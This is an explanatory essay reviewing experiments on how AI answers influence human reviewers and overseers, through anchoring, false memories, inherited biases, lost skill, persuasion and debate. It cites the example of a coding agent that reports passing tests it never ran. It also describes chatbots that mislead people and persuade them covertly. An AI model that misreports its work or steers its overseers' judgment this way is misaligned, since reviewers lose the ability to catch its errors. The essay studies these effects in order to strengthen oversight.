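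The paper describes the experiment as preregistered, but the plan is available only on request. It reports a difference of 0.52 standard deviations, within the range of 0.35 to 0.55 that its theory of anchoring predicted. But the difference calculated from its means and standard deviations is about 0.79, which is outside that range. The experiment is therefore better evidence that order matters than that the theory is right. An arbitrary number is also a poor substitute for an AI's answer, which usually carries some information.

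A study of online shopping offers a closer parallel to reading an agent's report and its log. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four Amazon products, each with customer reviews and an AI summary. They edited the summaries to be positive or negative regardless of the reviews. A summary shifted people's opinion of the product toward its own slant by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, but only 0.4 points when it came after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position.

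A sensible reader might do much the same, because a summary adds little after the reviews. The shoppers' choices had no right answer, so the experiment can't show that those who read the reviews first judged better. It is still a reason to open an agent's log before its report, even if the reviewer writes nothing down in between. Asking reviewers afterwards which source swayed them may not work, because the shoppers consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even when the summaries had influenced them more.

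### When people stick to their first answer

Reviewers can anchor on their own verdicts as well as on an AI's. The veterinary radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's assessment, or about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with it. The AI was more accurate than they were, so they probably got some answers wrong by sticking with their own. They also found the AI useful for only 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people find it tiring to reopen an analysis they have just finished.

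Some doctors do change their first answer after seeing the AI's. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) had five junior endocrinologists diagnose difficult cases alone and then again after reading an AI agent's output. When the AI disagreed with a wrong diagnosis, the doctors corrected it 35% to 47% of the time, depending on the doctor. They also sometimes adopted the AI's mistakes. The cases were much harder than the dog X-rays, and the doctors were right only about a third of the time when working alone, which may have made them more willing to reconsider. The agent was also built to draw on medical literature, whereas the radiologists saw only a confidence score and a flag.

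Time pressure seems to make people more likely to stay with whichever answer came first, whether it was the AI's or their own. In one experiment in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), people saw the AI's prediction first, and those with more time were more likely to move away from wrong predictions. In another, people answered first, and those with more time were more likely to accept the AI's recommendation. In a third, people under time pressure worked faster when the recommendation came before their own decision, and were about as accurate.

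*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders in medical diagnosis. It randomly assigned 70 US clinicians to see an analysis by a customised version of GPT-4 either before or after giving their own. Clinicians who went first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. Those who saw it from the start scored 85%, and the three-point difference in final scores could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better, by 8.9 points. They also averaged 631 seconds per case, against 688 for those who went first, though this difference could be chance too.

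The clinicians who went first did revise their answers. Their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The AI scored 87% alone, so they usually gained by taking its advice. The overall scores are weak evidence of how well either group would do with an AI that is often wrong.

### Keeping the AI from repeating the reviewer

The clinicians who went first may have gained less because they gave their answers to the AI, which then tended to repeat them. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases after the trial. All three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's analysis in 48% of cases when the clinician had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examines the same problem in simulations with eight models and finds that a clinician's reasoning can make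 an AI's later output better or worse.

If an AI repeats a reviewer's view back to her, she may take it as confirmation, although it adds little evidence. To prevent this, the AI should produce its answer without seeing her verdict, and the software should hide that answer until she has committed to a verdict. An agent usually writes its report without seeing her verdict, because it finishes the report before the review begins. The risk is greater when a reviewer discusses a case with an AI assistant and mentions what she thinks.

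### What independence costs

If an AI is usually right, a reviewer who ignores it will make more mistakes. Suppose that a reviewer is right about 55% of yes-or-no questions and an AI about 75%, and that their errors are unrelated. When she sees the AI's answer, she adopts it in 60% of cases, whether it is right or wrong, and keeps her own in the rest. Her results on 400 questions would look like this:

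| | Reviewer alone | Reviewer who sees the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI is right (300 questions) | 165 (55%) | 246 (82%) |
| Right when the AI is wrong (100 questions) | 55 (55%) | 22 (22%) |
| Right overall (400 questions) | 220 (55%) | 268 (67%) |

Her accuracy rises to 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 55% = 67%. But she can catch an AI error only if she keeps her own answer and that answer is right, so the share of errors she catches falls from 55% to 0.4 × 55% = 22%. If she adopted every AI answer, her accuracy would reach 75% and she would catch no errors. The crowdworkers who judged meals showed the same trade-off. When they saw the AI's advice from the start, their accuracy rose from 42% to 56% overall but fell from 49% to 8% on the meals the AI got wrong.

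For a doctor who wants the right diagnosis, 67% is better than 55%. But an overseer's verdict is meant to show the developer where the AI goes wrong, and it cannot do that if she copied it from the AI.

Whether to show the reviewer the AI's answer depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the example, seeing the answer leads the reviewer to accept 81 more correct answers and miss 33 more errors. Judging alone is better if a missed error does more than about 2.5 times as much harm as rejecting a correct answer (81 ÷ 33). If the AI were right 95% of the time and the reviewer still 55%, that threshold would rise to about 15.5. Missing a security hole in software that is about to ship could easily be that much worse than sending back sound code for another look, but missing a wrong label on a product review probably isn't that much worse than rejecting a correct one.

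Independence matters more when several people review the same work. Suppose nine such reviewers vote and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority will be right in 62% of the cases the AI gets wrong if they all judge alone, but in only 3% if they have all seen the AI's answers. Adding reviewers helps the first group catch more errors but makes the second group catch fewer, because each of its members is more likely to be wrong than right when the AI is wrong. The second group would still be more accurate overall, at about 75% compared with 62%, because it would nearly always reproduce the AI's answer.

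Accuracy should take priority over independence when the verdict is the final result, as in a diagnosis, or when another check already finds the AI's errors. Independence also helps little if the reviewer can barely do the task. Working alone, the reviewer in the example would disagree with the AI on 190 questions, and the AI would be wrong on only 55 of them (29%). The AI would be wrong almost as often (25%) on answers picked at random. Her disagreements would help only if someone else could find out whether she or the AI was right.

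The example also assumes that the reviewer adopts the AI's good and bad answers equally often. Some people are more selective, like the pathologists who gave more weight to an AI's better estimates. *Putting a human in the loop* found no sign of this when people supervised an algorithm's recommendations. They adjusted 64% of the recommendations with smaller errors and 60% of those with the largest errors, and they made smaller adjustments to the worst ones. It may also be too generous to assume that the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the AI's. If she tends to get the same questions wrong as the AI, she will catch fewer than 55% of its errors even when she works alone.

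A team can keep both benefits by recording one verdict before the reveal and another after it. The first verdicts show how often an independent reviewer disagrees with the AI, and the second can guide the decision. *WhoSaidIt* uses a similar arrangement for labelling text, in which an expert reviews the cases where people's first labels differ from the model's. The model has sometimes detected clues that people missed, such as an Italian remark that a dish did not look vegetarian, which hinted at the speaker's diet. The team should keep the first verdict unchanged, because the experiments on defendants suggest that only the first is protected from the AI's influence.

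### Evidence that people do better with AI

Some of the best evidence for AI support comes from breast cancer screening. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results of a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual two radiologists without AI, and raised no more false alarms. This suggests that radiologists using AI were better at telling cancer from healthy tissue, not just more willing to flag scans. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though that difference could be due to chance.

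The trial compared two complete screening procedures. No group of radiologists judged the scans before seeing the AI's assessment, so the result does not show which order is better. The radiologists were also looking for cancer, not for mistakes by the AI. The trial is a good reason not to withhold useful AI support from people whose job is to find tumours, but it does not measure how well they would notice if the software started to fail.

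Results across many tasks are less encouraging. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI teams did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone (cited in Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*). This is a demanding comparison. The reviewer in the example improves from 55% to 67% with the AI's help, but she would count as a failure because the AI alone reaches 75%. The meta-analysis also found that teams tended to gain when the person was better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better.

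Guo and colleagues propose a way to calculate whether a reviewer has anything to add. They compare the best decisions that anyone could make from the AI's answers alone with the best decisions possible from the AI's answers and the reviewer's together:

value of the reviewer = best expected result with both − best expected result with the AI alone.

In the example, this value is zero if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Even when the reviewer disagrees with the AI, the AI is right in 135 of 190 cases (71%), so the best rule is to follow it every time. Her disagreements become useful only if a missed error is more than about 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm. A team could estimate this value for its own reviewers on questions with known answers, but the reviewers would have to record their verdicts before seeing the AI's answers. Otherwise the team could not tell what the reviewers knew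 from what they had copied from the AI.

### Writing the criteria first

People can also commit to criteria instead of a verdict. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) describes a tool for evaluating long AI-written answers this way. A human expert decides which pieces of information, called nuggets, a good answer must have, should have or should avoid. A language model then checks every answer for them. Dietz argues that people who correct an AI judge's scores become anchored to those scores, while people who score long answers without help tend to be inconsistent and to change their standards as they go.

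To create a nugget, the expert reads some answers and highlights a passage or writes a note, which the language model turns into a clear question. In one example, a note about avocados and crime becomes a question about how rising demand has contributed to criminal activity in Mexico. The expert can edit the question and see which answers would satisfy it, according to the model. The model can help with the wording but isn't allowed to suggest what matters.

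The same idea could help the reviewer of a coding agent. Before reading the agent's report, she could write down a criterion such as "The log contains a command that runs the tests, issued after the last change to the code." Software could then check the log for such a command. A dozen text searches through the test files would not meet the criterion, whatever the agent reported. Forensic analysts do something similar when they record what would count as a match before they see the suspect's profile.

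Dietz presents a prototype but reports no experiment on whether it makes evaluators more accurate or more independent. Its users read AI-written answers while they choose their criteria, so they may overlook something important that all the answers leave out. Dietz recommends showing the answers in random order and hiding which system wrote each one, which should prevent favouritism but does not address shared omissions. Later, the expert sees how the systems rank and can change the weight of each category if the ranking does not match her impression. That could reintroduce confirmation bias, unless the team fixes the criteria and weights before anyone sees the ranking.

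Criteria written in advance also cover only problems that someone anticipated. An agent might run every test after its last change and still delete a file that no test covers. Someone would have to read at least part of the log without a checklist to notice that.

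## Does the influence remain when the person later judges alone?

If a reviewer records her verdict before seeing the AI's answer, that answer can't influence the verdict, but what she absorbed from the AI on earlier work still can. Reading hundreds of agents' reports could leave her with false memories of what particular agents did, different standards for good work, or less skill at checking it herself. These effects need different remedies. She can correct a false memory by reopening the log, but if her standards have shifted, she will apply the shifted standards to the log as well. Rebuilding lost skill takes practice.

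None of the participants in the studies below were professional overseers of AI. Most were students or people recruited online, and the few professionals were doctors. The results show that carry-over can happen, and sometimes how, but not how large it is among people who evaluate models for a living. It could be smaller, because overseers know their job is to find faults, and experienced people often rely on AI somewhat less. It could also be larger, because overseers may read AI output every day for months, while many of these experiments exposed people to it for only a few minutes.

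### Remembering things that did not happen

Chatbots can contaminate a witness's memory much as a human interviewer can. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. Some then answered a survey of 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One asked about a security camera where the robbers had "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot. Other participants got the same questions from a chatbot with a fixed script, or from a generative chatbot that also commented on their answers. A control group skipped this stage.

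The researchers had instructed the generative chatbot to agree with whatever people said. When someone confirmed the false detail about the car, the chatbot praised their attention and added that the camera had probably filmed the car. Everyone took a memory test immediately afterwards and again a week later. The table shows the average share of the five false details that people accepted.

| Questioning after the video | Straight afterwards | One week later |
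|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

People who had talked to the generative chatbot accepted as many false details after a week as they had at first. But the control group's rate nearly doubled, so the chatbot's effect, measured as the gap between the two groups, shrank by more than a third, from about 26 percentage points to 16. The first memory test may have caused some of the control group's rise by introducing the false details to people who had not met them before.

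After a week, people who had talked to the generative chatbot were still more confident in their false memories than the control group was, while all groups were similarly confident in their true memories. The chatbot users' confidence was therefore a poorer guide to which memories were true, although they were still less confident in the false ones. The chatbot's praise may have had the same effect as the remark "Good, you identified the suspect" in the lineup experiment. Because the researchers had told the chatbot to agree, the results don't show how often an ordinary assistant would mislead people. Participants who knew more about AI technology formed more false memories, although those who were more used to chatbots formed fewer.

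A second experiment is closer to the situation of a reviewer who reads a log and then discusses it with the agent. In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article. Some then read an honest or a misleading summary of it, some discussed it with an honest or a misleading chatbot, and the rest did neither. The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading chatbot increased them significantly more. According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*, people who talked to the misleading chatbot were also the least confident in what they remembered, including the parts that were true. This differs from the robbery experiment, perhaps because the chatbot in that one praised people's answers.

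These results suggest that questioning an agent about its work is riskier than reading its report, at least if the agent says false things. The two experiments share several researchers, so replications by other groups would be useful. An MIT Media Lab overview describes a third study from the same group, in which people saw original photographs and later altered versions. AI-generated videos made from AI-edited photographs led to about twice as many false recollections as unedited photographs did.

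### Repeating the AI's mistakes without the AI

Unlike a false memory, which usually concerns one event, a changed standard can affect every later case. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) asked people to diagnose an invented disease from images of tissue by judging whether dark or light cells were more common among the 2,500 in each image. Some participants saw a label from a supposed AI above each image. The labels were correct except on one kind of image with a 60–40 split, which the AI always mislabelled. These images were easy to judge without help, and people who had never seen the AI's labels got only about 6% of them wrong.

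The researchers then switched the AI off and had people continue alone. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), they repeated the procedure with 243 people and told some of them beforehand that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misjudged the kind of image that the AI always got wrong.

| Order of work | First part | Second part |
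|---|---|---|
| With AI, then alone (2023, second experiment) | 35% | 18% |
| Alone throughout (2023, second experiment) | 6% | 5% |
| With AI, then alone (2023, third experiment) | 37% | 33% |
| Alone, then with AI (2023, third experiment) | 7% | 37% |
| With AI, then alone (2026) | 35% | 24% |
| With AI after a warning, then alone (2026) | 32% | 15% |
| Alone throughout after the same warning (2026) | 4% | 6% |

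In all three experiments, people who had used the AI without a warning kept making its mistake after it was removed, at several times the rate of people who had never used it. Their error rate clearly fell after the removal in two experiments, but the fall was not statistically significant in the other. In that experiment the AI was wrong on 10 of 40 images, compared with 10 of 60 in the other two, though nobody has shown that this caused the difference. In the same experiment, people who had judged 40 images correctly on their own still followed the AI's wrong labels when these appeared.

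People may have learned a different boundary between healthy and diseased tissue. It seems less likely that they had stopped looking closely and took time to start again, because they should then also have made mistakes on images with the opposite split, which were about as hard. In the 2023 experiments they got only 1% or 2% of those wrong after the AI was removed.

Their answers on a new kind of image support this. Once the AI was off, the researchers added images with equal numbers of dark and light cells. These images had no right answer, and the AI had never labelled any like them. In the third experiment of 2023, people who had used the AI put 74% of these in the category that matched its bias, compared with 53% for people who had not yet used it. A reviewer could similarly apply a mistaken idea of what counts as a test to new cases.

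This happened even though 81% of participants in the same experiment said they had noticed errors in the AI's recommendations.

The warning may have helped somewhat. In an earlier experiment in the 2026 paper, with 198 people, warned people made significantly fewer of the AI's mistakes overall. In the experiment shown in the table, they also made fewer of these mistakes after the AI was gone (15% against 24%), but the difference was not significant. Vicente and Matute still conclude that the warning reduced carry-over, because the unwarned group differed significantly from people who had never used the AI and the warned group did not. This is weak evidence, because with groups of about 80, a real difference between 15% (warned) and 6% (never used the AI) could easily fail to reach significance. The two experiments that compared warned and unwarned people on the evenly split images found no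 significant effect of warnings.

The task also could not show whether warnings might make reviewers suspicious enough to reject correct answers. People could judge every image correctly without help, so they lost nothing by distrusting the AI.

It is unclear how long such learning lasts. The 2023 paper describes the influence as long-term, but participants judged alone straight after the AI was switched off, and the sessions with the 198 people took about 14 minutes on average. Such learning may happen in real work too. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues of clinicians who repeatedly saw an AI model's predictions and unintentionally changed how they made decisions. The clinicians seemed to have worked out the model's criteria intuitively, but a case study can't rule out other reasons for the change.

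### What judging first does not prevent

The studies of commit before reveal in the previous section mostly tested whether an AI's answer changed a person's verdict on the same item. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested whether seeing an AI's answers to earlier items changes the verdicts people give on later items before they see the AI's answer. In each trial, participants saw a set of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. They then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. Half of the sets were sad and half were happy, but the AI called about 65% of them sad.

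Before they worked with the AI, the 50 participants called half of the sets of faces sad. They then judged 300 sets with it, always answering before they saw its answer. In these first answers, they called 51% of the sets sad in the first block of trials and 61% in the last. The AI's answer about the current faces could not have caused this drift. Recording a verdict first therefore makes it independent of the AI's answer to that item, but not of what the reviewer has learned from the AI on earlier items.

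People who saw other people's answers instead of the AI's showed no such drift, partly because those answers were less biased. Participants' beliefs about the source also mattered. They called 55% of the sets sad by the last block when the researchers presented the AI's answers as a person's, and about the same percentage when the researchers presented people's answers as an AI's.

The AI had learned its bias from people. Glickman and Sharot trained it on 5,000 answers from an earlier group, who had called 53% of the sets sad. Training made that slight bias much stronger because the answers were inconsistent. The researchers also trained the same kind of model on correct labels with a small bias added, so that 53% were "sad", and it was no more biased than its labels. When they trained it on random labels, 53% of them "sad", it called every set sad. If labels contain no other pattern to learn,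 a model makes the fewest mistakes by always giving the more common answer.

The same process could affect AI oversight. Suppose reviewers disagree a lot about borderline runs but lean slightly towards passing them. A model trained on their verdicts might learn to pass nearly all of them, and new reviewers guided by its assessments may become more lenient too. Glickman and Sharot tested one round of this process with judgments of faces. It is still unknown whether it happens with judgments of AI systems, or how long the bias lasts once people stop seeing the AI's answers.

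An accurate AI can improve people's independent judgment. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right, and saw an algorithm's estimate only after giving their own. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that guessed about 25 points too high raised people's estimates by about 2 points. When 50 other people worked only with the biased algorithm, they overestimated by 5 points on average, and their overestimation grew with practice.

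People misjudged these influences, as the online shoppers had misjudged which source swayed them. They thought the accurate algorithm had affected them more than the biased one, although the two had affected them equally.

An AI can have this effect without recommending anything. Glickman and Sharot showed people pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which were of white men. Participants chose a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager in 32% of trials before seeing the pictures and in 38% afterwards. A control group who looked at abstract patterns showed no such increase. Reviewers who read many runs from the same model might similarly pick up a sense of what normal work looks like, though the experiment did not test that.

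### Losing the skill

The best-known evidence that AI can erode professional skill comes from a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. It covered 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland who were looking for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced an AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, and the doctors then used it in some procedures but not in others.

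In procedures done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients during the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients during the three months after. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Other changes between the two periods could also have lowered the detection rate, because the study had no comparison group of similar centres that went without AI. Critics pointed to the workload. The number of colonoscopies in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and busier doctors may have searched less carefully. The patients may also have differed. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Something may have made adenomas rarer or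 harder to find, although doctors who had lost skill might also do worse with AI's help.

If the AI did cause the drop, the doctors may have kept their skill but become used to waiting for the software to highlight a growth, and so searched less actively when it was off. A reminder might correct that, but it would not restore lost skill. The study could not distinguish lost skill from less active searching, and it followed the doctors for only three months after the AI arrived.

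Novices in the lung-scan experiment by He and colleagues showed the opposite effect, doing better without AI after practising with it. This may be because beginners have more to learn from an AI and experts have more skill to lose, but that is only a guess, since the studies also differ in task and design. In AI oversight, the comparable skill is working out from a raw log what an agent did. A reviewer who always starts from a summary may get less practice at this, or may learn from good summaries what to look for.

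### How long persuasion lasts

Studies of political persuasion have followed people for longer than most of the experiments on memory and standards. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 3,160 participants, some of whom used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks, it moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a two-answer question. A single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly moved people by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The open conversation came after a period of ordinary chatbot use, so its effect probably had less time to fade.

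Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force their users into an openly persuasive conversation. This doesn't reassure us about overseers, whose job often requires them to read an agent's case for its own work. The covert result is more encouraging, since it suggests that occasional remarks do little to change established opinions, even over two months. But people had no settled view about faces and dots, and those judgments drifted within a single session. Standards for judging a new kind of agent might be more like those judgments than like opinions on economic policy, but none of these experiments compares them.

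Part of the effect of an open conversation can last for weeks. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) measured people's views on British political issues before and after they talked to a model that was trying to persuade them. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained. The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* reports that about a third remained after a month in experiments on attitudes to election candidates. Most of the effect had faded in both cases, but a reviewer who reads new reports every day doesn't have a month-long break in which it could fade.

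An AI can have a lasting influence on someone without changing which side they take. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an AI tried to strengthen some people's political views and weaken other people's. It made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that it could make them more confident. If the same happened in oversight, an agent that argued against a reviewer's doubts might leave her still doubtful but less willing to object. Detecting this would require her to record her confidence as well as her verdict.

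One small study reports an effect that did not fade. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale and then discuss them with chatbots. For acts that people had rated above the midpoint, a chatbot argued for leniency, and the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0. Two weeks later it was 6.8 among the 47 people who returned. The paper reports that the effect grew stronger, but the further change was not statistically significant.

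The design also makes the size of the effect hard to estimate. The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way when people repeat them, so some of the shift could have happened without persuasion. Ratings in the control condition stayed stable, but the scenarios there had average ratings near the middle, so this does little to rule out that explanation. Teng and colleagues report additional analyses that did exclude it. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, so they may not have noticed its influence.

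Later corrections can undo some of the damage. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. When the researchers told the model to argue for the theory, people came to believe it more. They also found the model more informative, and trusted AI more afterwards, than people whose model had argued against the theory. A later correction reversed the increase in belief.

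A team that discovers a false claim in an agent's report could likewise tell everyone who reviewed that run. If reviewers respond as these participants did, the correction would probably help them judge the run again. It might do less to change a standard they had learned from a hundred similar reports, because there would be no single false claim to correct.

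## Does hearing both sides of an AI debate protect the judge?

In most of the experiments described so far, people heard one AI's answer and nobody argued against it. Debate gives the AI an opponent, so each side has a reason to expose the other's misleading arguments. Debate is almost the reverse of commit before reveal, because the judge reads persuasive AI writing from both sides before she decides. Unlike most of the safeguards from criminal investigation, debate has been tested on people judging an AI's claims.

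### How a debate runs

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as an oversight method in 2018. Two debaters, often copies of the same model, make short arguments for opposite answers over several rounds. A judge, either a person or a weaker AI, then picks the winner. A developer can train the debaters on these verdicts, which rewards each debater for pointing out the other's errors.

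The order of turns varies. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) had both debaters write at the same time, so neither saw the other's argument until the next round. The researchers chose this format because earlier work suggested that judges may favour the second speaker when one debater replies to the other within a round. In some versions, the judge can also question the debaters.

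The case for debate rests on the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose two debaters argue about the coding agent that reported passing tests it had never run. The debater defending the agent points to a dozen operations involving the test files. Its opponent replies that every command the agent ran was a text search, and quotes a few. The judge can then settle the matter by checking what those commands do, without interpreting the whole log. A single adviser who wanted her to pass the work would have no reason to mention them.

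Hearing both sides protects the judge only if she recognises the decisive point when she sees it. Irving and Amanda Askell argued in 2019 that human biases make this uncertain, and that AI safety therefore needs social scientists to run experiments on people.

Mathematical work on debate does not remove this uncertainty. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that formal proofs about debate treat the human's judgments as correct by definition. The proofs can show that a dishonest debater will lose if the judge answers a few small questions properly, but they don't show what happens if the debater has influenced her answers. The paper also gives guarantees for a person who checks a single AI's claims, but these depend partly on how often the person makes mistakes in the checks. Someone would still have to measure that rate in practice, and contamination could raise it.

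### Early results with human judges

In an early experiment in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer questions about stories they had not been able to read in full. A year later, Julian Michael and colleagues let debaters read a text that was hidden from the judge. Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Many of the errors in consultancy occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters, and human judges reached up to 88% accuracy after debate. They also found that stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with these consultants more often whether the consultants were right or wrong.

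In these experiments, the researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. This makes the comparison clean, but a judge who always trusted the consultant would be right only 50% of the time. Developers more often have a model that picks its own answer and is usually right. In that situation, called open consultancy, trusting the model works much better, so debate has to outperform a stronger baseline.

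### Both arguments, from a model with its own view

Recchia and colleagues tested this situation with 192 people recruited online. Each person answered four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants estimated how likely each answer was, discussed the question with a chatbot, and then gave new estimates. They could not use the internet. The researchers told them that the chatbot was usually but not always right. When asked directly beforehand, the model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly.

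Half of the participants also read an AI-written argument for each answer before the conversation. They saw a one-round debate without rebuttals, then talked with a model that had its own view.

Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after the conversation. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done slightly better by copying its answers. Those who had read both arguments reached 73% accuracy, compared with 69% for those who had not, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved.

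Reading both arguments did weaken the model's pull. Recchia and colleagues measured this in log-odds, where a probability p becomes

log-odds = ln[p ÷ (1 − p)].

People moved towards the model's answer by an average of 1.60 in log-odds without the arguments, enough to take someone from 50% to 83%, and by 1.07 with them, enough to reach 74%. Across both groups, people moved further when the model was right (1.51) than when it was wrong (0.80), so they were responding partly to real evidence. But the 0.80 shift would still take an undecided person to 69% confidence in a wrong answer.

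On the questions the model got wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than people who had not. Their accuracy showed no matching drop on the questions the model got right. This is the benefit an overseer needs most, though Recchia and colleagues had not planned the comparison.

The arguments also made people's probabilities less accurate overall. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between stated probabilities and what turned out to be true, was 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without them (lower is better). People who had not read the arguments trusted the model more, which made their probabilities more accurate because the model was usually right. With a less accurate model, the result might have been the opposite.

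Each of the 192 people faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them (38%) gave the right answer. Recchia and colleagues read the conversations and found that in 20 of these cases the model had argued for the right answer this time, so the person only had to agree. Another 12 people had answered by mistake, broken the rules, already known the answer or learned nothing useful. The remaining 40 (21% of the 192) had drawn out contradictions or pieced together the answer from what the model told them.

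That is a low catch rate, and Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work on a model that deceives competently or is consistently wrong. The experiment used models from 2023, and current ones might be harder to catch contradicting themselves.

### Research that strengthens a wrong answer

In a second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and access to the internet. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a second estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final estimate. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

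The lists did not help. People were right 73% of the time with them and 74% without. Among the first 67 participants, those with lists did slightly worse (72% against 74%). Recchia and colleagues asked experts to assess GPT-4's suggestions for the questions it had got wrong. The experts thought only 39% of these suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

More worryingly, doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. Some participants said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as a sign that it was right. One of them wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Research had the same effect on the last 39 participants, who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer.

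Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but another possible explanation is that online searches turn up misleading information on the same questions GPT-4 gets wrong. People might then grow more confident in the wrong answer even without seeing GPT-4's. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to randomly assign some people to do the research without an AI's answer.

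Ten people did work this way, but the researchers recruited them separately. They were right 73% of the time, about as often as people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4 to 6 in the other groups. Two scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 main participants, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the same AI answer may have made people's scores more alike by helping the weakest and holding back the strongest, but ten people are too few to establish this.

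The study matters for debates in which the judge knows or can guess the model's answer beforehand, although it did not include a debate. Recchia and colleagues call the answer's influence on the judge an implicit consultancy effect.

### Does questioning the model help?

An influential 2022 experiment suggested that people could supervise a model simply by talking to it. Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who discussed difficult questions with a language model did better than the model alone or people working without it. They thought cross-examining the model and asking it for specific facts might have helped.

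Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found a less impressive explanation for part of the result. On factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they did not. In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, the figures were 3.6 and 5.8. In the original data, people were most accurate when they did not consult the model. People may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

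This does not show that questioning the model did harm, because people probably asked more when a question was hard. The pattern also did not appear on questions about long stories, where people could rarely know the answer already because they had too little time to read the whole text. But the simple strategy would be enough to beat both the person and the model without any skill at spotting the model's mistakes. It would stop working once the model knew everything the person knew.

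### Judges with strong beliefs

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied judges who already had firm views about COVID-19. They screened 650 people and chose 68, half with mainstream beliefs and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed whether specific claims were true, such as a claim that homemade cloth masks block viral particles less well than surgical masks. They first gave a verdict and their confidence in it, then heard from either two debaters or one consultant, who was assigned a side at random. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with access to reference sources. Each session had three rounds, and the judge could ask questions in every round.

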